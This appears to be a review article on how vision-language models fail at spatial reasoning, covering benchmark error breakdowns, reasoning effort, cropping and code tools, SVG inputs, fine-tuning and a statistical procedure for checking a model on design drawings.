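Their interventions give this only weak support. Suppressing the spatial heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score on VSR, a true-or-false test, from 62.5% to 21.8%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had lost more than its spatial ability and was probably no longer giving usable answers. The heads are therefore necessary for answering, but strengthening them raised the score only to 63.7%, which is two or three more correct answers on 200 questions.

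### Sizes and larger arrangements

These experiments need access to a model's internal numbers, so they cover only open models. Kang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Wang and Xu tested models with up to 32 billion. GPT-6 Astra and the other leading commercial models may work differently, and outsiders can't check.

Most of the questions concern one object's position or the relation between two objects. Cui and colleagues used three objects but did not examine relations such as "between" or trace how models handle depth.

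These experiments have hardly examined proportions. Kang and colleagues extracted spatial IDs from objects of three sizes and found that the IDs were much the same, so a spatial ID encodes the door's position but little about its size. The 4 by 4 grid is also coarse. On the example house's 512-pixel canvas, each cell would be 128 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the door.

Researchers could use the same method to look for a size signal. They would show the model a door at several heights, average the numbers for the word "door", and subtract that average from the numbers at each height to get the signal for that height. They would then add the signal for a taller door and check whether the model's height estimate increases. Wang and Xu have already used the method for colour, and they list size among the properties they did not test.

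Assembly would be harder to study this way because a tangram solution depends on the positions and rotations of seven pieces at once. Flipping a model's answer about two objects doesn't show whether or how it keeps track of that many locations.

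## Choosing a remedy and checking the result

Users of a commercial model can change how long it reasons, what input it receives, which tools it may use and sometimes its training, but they can't edit its weights directly. Which of the available changes helps depends on the cause of the error.

### What recent models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer within a couple of minutes. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A judge model named a cause for each wrong answer. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. A second judge model from another company chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

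Only 58% of the questions include a picture, so the models must have gotten picture questions wrong about twice as often as text questions, if not more. The overall scores are less informative about everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, introduced a different kind of test. Its 522 questions are about what a picture or video implies without showing it, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 25 models with 53.6%, and people scored 93.1%. The researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces, 41% to failing to infer what the picture doesn't show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On questions about whether something would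 fit or work, misjudged size caused 62% of the failures.

The 53% share for perception is higher than one would expect, given that the researchers had rejected any question that a sharp close-up would settle. It may even be too low, because the largest single cause, missing a decisive visual clue (21%), is classed as a failure of inference but could just as well count as perception. Moving it would raise the share for perception to 74%, close to the figure from *Humanity's First Exam*.

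### Reasoning for longer

Many models let the user set how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues compared these settings using groups of four similar questions. A model got credit for a group only if it answered each of the four questions correctly four times. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 6,616 tokens of reasoning per question at high effort and 29 at low effort. Switching from high to low effort lowered its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

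Low effort is therefore a poor choice for arithmetic about a drawing, but high effort won't help much if the model misreads the drawing. The effect also depends on the model. Over all the questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon's stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues found similarly uneven results on their spatial questions. This table gives the percentage of correct answers at medium effort and at the highest effort tested.

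| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this fit or work? (41 questions) | 41 → 56 | 54 → 56 | 34 → 34 |
| What does the scene look like from another place? (50) | 30 → 44 | 46 → 40 | 48 → 38 |
| What can someone or something reach? (27) | 22 → 22 | 63 → 59 | 41 → 52 |

Each setting had one run, so most of these changes could be chance. Gemini's ten-point drop amounts to five questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between models in the last row, where Claude Opus 5.5 answered 16 or 17 of the 27 questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered six. For questions about reach, switching models would have helped far more than raising the effort.

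Reasoning in words can also make spatial answers worse. *Causal Spatial* (2026) tests models on questions about what would happen if something in a picture moved, such as whether a car would hit a vase if it drove forward. Its tests included two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one trained to reason at length. On questions involving several objects, the reasoning version scored 29.71%, against 35.85% for the ordinary one. The reasoning version also chose "Not sure" less often (1.79% against 7.89%).

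The paper argues that the written reasoning drifts away from the picture. In one example, a model reasoned, without support from the picture, that a banana was longer than the depth of a box, and concluded that the banana would not fit. But the two versions differ in their training as well as in how much they write. With the larger Qwen3-VL-30B, the reasoning version scored higher over the whole test, at 50.50% against 45.80%.

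There is also evidence that reasoning helps. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) found that most commercial and open models did badly on spatial relations, but that reasoning models did surprisingly well. In models that reason step by step, errors in reasoning about where the objects were limited the score, rather than failures to find them.

A user can find out whether the error lies in the objects' positions or in the reasoning about them by asking the model to list where each object is before it answers. More reasoning may help if the list is right and the answer is wrong, but if the list is wrong, more reasoning will start from the same mistake.

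### Cropping and measuring with code

A closer view helps most with small parts. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet two squares side by side and asked whether the right one was rotated. The model missed a 1° rotation whenever the squares were 28 pixels wide or smaller, and detected it when they were 56 or 112 pixels wide. Judging by the published scores, each setting had about three trials, so the threshold is rough.

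The window of the example house is 24 pixels wide, so a model like this one would probably miss a slight tilt. Drawing the house at four times the scale would make the window 96 pixels wide. Enlarging works for SVG, which a program can draw at any size, and for a large scan that the model would otherwise shrink, but it adds no detail to a small photograph.

Guo and colleagues tested a broader version of this remedy by running models inside Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that can run programs and inspect a picture repeatedly. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored highest, at 59.3%. The next table totals the failures by cause across four combinations of model and agent.

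| Cause of the failure | Model called once | Model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed a decisive clue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged the direction something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |

Looking at the image again reduced every kind of error except errors about depth. When a lamp in front of a house overlaps the roof, a crop only enlarges the overlap. To judge depth, a model needs information that the crop doesn't contain, such as a photograph from another side or a measured distance.

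The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools, because the two Claude models also wrote more than ten times as much reasoning in Claude Code as they did in a single call. Some agents analysed a picture for so long that they abandoned a correct first reading. Failed runs had a median of 81 steps, against 67 for successful ones.

For a proportion, the program should measure as well as crop. Counting pixels worked well on the coloured floor plans because the program could use the colours to identify what to count. On an ordinary drawing, someone has to check that the program has found the right shapes before trusting its numbers.

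### Supplying exact data with the picture

If a drawing exists as vector code, the model can receive the code as well as the picture. Lee and Sarvghad (2026), in *SVG Decomposition for Enhancing Large Multimodal Models Visualization Comprehension*, tested this with 75 floor plans and three models from 2024 and early 2025. The models had to count the rooms, name them, and find routes between them. Each model did these tasks with the picture alone, the SVG code alone, and both. The arrows in this table go from the result with the picture alone to the result with both.

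| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rooms, simpler plans | 85% → 100% | 95% → 90% | 50% → 60% |
| Count the rooms, more complex plans | 75% → 96% | 61% → 60% | 17% → 39% |
| Find a valid route, simpler plans | 74% → 69% | 61% → 65% | 26% → 5% |
| Find a valid route, more complex plans | 62% → 68% | 55% → 73% | 23% → 1% |

Adding the code improved room names for all three models. It also improved room counts for GPT-4o and Llama, but not for Claude. Lee and Sarvghad conclude that the code often hinders route-finding, but their results support this mainly for the code alone, which lowered five of the six route scores. With both inputs, three of the six scores rose, and Llama had the worst results.

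The percentages fit totals of 147 routes in simpler plans and 95 in more complex ones, fewer than the 384 and 598 that the paper lists. GPT-4o's loss on the simpler plans would then be seven routes, which could be chance, while Claude's gain on the complex plans would be 17 routes, which is less likely to be chance.

Code works well for counting and naming rooms because the file lists each room and its label. Finding a route also requires knowing which rooms connect, which a model has to infer from door shapes on the walls between room outlines. When GPT-4o had the code, every invalid route it gave passed through a wall or between rooms that weren't adjacent. A safer method is to have a program list the pairs of rooms that share a door, check the list, and then have the program find the shortest route.

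Information about the camera can help in a similar way. *Same Space or Not* tested several remedies with GPT-6 Astra on 100 of its questions, which ask models to pick the one picture of a room that contradicts three others. A choice counted as explained only if the model gave correct and sufficient visible evidence.

| Remedy | Right choice | Right choice, explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
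| Advice on how to compare the pictures | 40% | 23% |
| The same advice, with a description of the scene first | 37% | 29% |
| A list of the six kinds of change that can occur | 44% | 32% |
| The list and the advice | 48% | 34% |
| Building a 3D reconstruction and inspecting it | 47% | 34% |
| The advice and the exact camera positions | 61% | 48% |

The camera positions helped most when an object had moved. GPT-6 Astra found four of 20 such changes with the advice alone and 14 with the camera positions. Knowing where each picture was taken lets a model work out whether a chair appears in a different place because the chair moved or because the camera did.

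All of these gains are probably too large. The researchers picked 100 questions of which the model had already answered exactly 24 correctly, although it scored 39.7% on the full test. They compared the remedies with those old answers instead of asking the model again without a remedy. Some of the 76 wrong answers were probably due to chance, and a second try would have corrected a few of them. The comparison between remedies is more reliable, and it shows that exact data helped more than advice.

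### Redrawing the picture first

When no vector file exists, the model can be asked to write one. Kanade and Ganu tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven kinds of question, such as counting the shapes of one colour or finding the figure that matches a target. Each model converted the picture to SVG, then answered using only that code.

Scores fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons, rose in two and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o dropped from 83% to 33% at finding the matching figure among slightly altered ones. Claude dropped from 56% to 11% at finding a figure against a cluttered background. In the redrawn pictures, some circles had become ovals, some shapes were rotated incorrectly, and others were missing or invented. Any such mistake carries over into the answer, because the model no longer looks at the original picture.

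In the floor-plan study, by contrast, the code came from the original files and was exact. Redrawing a picture as code adds no information, so it can help only if the model reasons better about code than about pictures and also copies accurately. These models are from 2024, and newer ones copy better. GPT-6 Astra placed lines almost perfectly when it rebuilt bridge drawings, so redrawing may now be worth testing again on clean drawings.

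Redrawing is more dependable as a diagnosis. Displaying the model's SVG next to the original shows which shape the model misread, something a wrong final answer doesn't show.

### Revising from a rendered result

A model that draws by writing code can look at the resulting image and correct the code. This method suits small coding mistakes, such as a roof that floats above its wall. It works least well for a model that has trouble with perception, because the model must see a mistake to fix it. For instance, GPT-4o's corrections did not fix the arrangement of its Palladian villa.

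*Causal Spatial* suggests how much a good picture can help. The researchers generated video frames of what would happen after a movement and gave them to Qwen3-VL-30B along with the question. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on collisions and 2.2 points on the paths of moving objects, but fell slightly on questions about what would become hidden. When they replaced the generated frames with true ones that they had checked by hand, accuracy on collisions rose from 47.0% to 60.6% with two objects and from 30.2% to 52.1% with more. People scored 87% and 79% without extra frames.

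The model often misread what had happened even when shown the correct outcome. The same weakness would limit a model that inspects its own drawing. In another example, from *Same Space or Not*, GPT-6 Astra built a 3D reconstruction of the room and viewed it from each camera position, but it did no better than with a well-written prompt and found only three of the 20 moved objects.

Feedback is more useful when a program supplies it. Given a picture of a roof floating above its wall, the model has to notice the gap itself. A program can report that the roof's lower edge is at y = 130 and the wall's top edge is at y = 160, so the model then has to correct a number in text.

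### Training on the task

Training suits someone who has many examples of one task with known answers. For *Same Space or Not*, the researchers trained the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 questions, each in four orders, and tested it on 201 questions about other rooms. They left the vision encoder and connector unchanged.

| Training | All questions | Object turned on the spot | Object moved |
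|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.89% | 23.88% | 23.53% |
| Correct answers only | 33.33% | 32.84% | 31.37% |
| Answers with an explanation of the change | 41.79% | 58.21% | 31.37% |

The small model's accuracy nearly doubled, to slightly above GPT-6 Astra Pro's score on the full test but only about half the human score. It learned little from the correct answers alone, since always choosing the second picture would have scored 29.4%. Adding explanations produced 17 more right answers, equal to the entire gain on rotated objects. The best commercial model got fewer than one in ten of the rotated objects right.

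Much of the new skill was unstable. When the researchers showed the same four pictures in four different orders, the model trained with explanations averaged 38.9% accuracy but answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four orders. The gain on turned objects didn't extend to moved ones. Each method had only one training run, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

A large training set does not guarantee a large improvement. Kanade and Ganu trained the same small model on about 67,000 examples built like their test, and its average score rose only from 40.9% to 51.8%, compared with 94% for people. It improved from 50% to 93% at finding matching figures but fell from 82% to 61% at counting shapes of a given colour. For the coloured blocks, 800 examples produced a large gain, but only on the question the model had practised. Fine-tuned models can also do worse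 than general-purpose ones. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' chart experiments, the models they had fine-tuned made larger errors than models such as GPT-4o.

After training, a model therefore needs a test on the questions it didn't practise, including those it could answer before.

### A checking procedure for design work

A designer can test a model on drawings like their own before relying on it. Relations, proportions and fit need separate questions, because a model can be good at one and poor at another. The three rectangles of the example house show how this works.

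| Ability | Question | The same question reworded | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Is the door left of the window? | Is the window right of the door? | The door ends at x = 192 and the window starts at 336, so yes |
| Proportion | What share of the wall's height is the door? | How many times as high as the door is the wall? | 96 / 320 = 30%, and 320 / 96 is about 3.3 |
| Fit | Is the window entirely inside the wall? | Does any part of the window stick out of the wall? | The window spans x = 336 to 360 and y = 224 to 248, and the wall x = 96 to 416 and y = 160 to 480, so it is inside |

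In the finished design, anything in the last column is better left to a program if the coordinates are available. The model is still needed to judge questions that have no formula, such as whether the drawing looks like a house. When only a scan exists, a person can measure the few dimensions that matter most.

Rewording a question finds errors that repeating it misses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of the questions correctly all four times and 2.1% incorrectly all four times. Its answers varied on only 0.4%. When such a model makes a mistake, asking the same question again will almost always produce the same mistake. Repetition is more useful with a small model like GPT-6 Luna, whose answers varied on about a quarter of the questions.

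A small change in the question often changed the result. When a leading model failed a group of questions, it usually got only one of them wrong. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. Changing the drawing, for example by mirroring the house or moving it a few pixels, serves the same purpose as changing the words.

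The tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 7% of their wrong answers, and Google's did so in 14%. Anthropic's did so in 39%, but Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often those models hedge when they are right. Small errors are also easy to overlook, and in 40% of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

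A model may reach a correct answer from a wrong reading. In *Same Space or Not*, 29.5% of the models' correct choices lacked valid evidence. Kanade and Ganu found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread details in 29% of the picture puzzles it answered correctly. A tester can ask the model to name the edges or objects it relied on, and check those as well as the answer.

How many questions are enough depends on how rare the errors have to be. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

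(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model answers 30 questions without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A single mistake in the 30 raises the limit to about 15%. Ruling out an error rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 questions without an error, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble the real work. Thirty repeats of one question aren't independent, since GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly vary between tries. The 30 questions need to come from different drawings, including crowded ones with small parts. The test also needs to be repeated for each new version of the model, because a newer model can do worse. GPT-5.5, for example, did far worse than GPT-4o at recognizing animals made of typed symbols.
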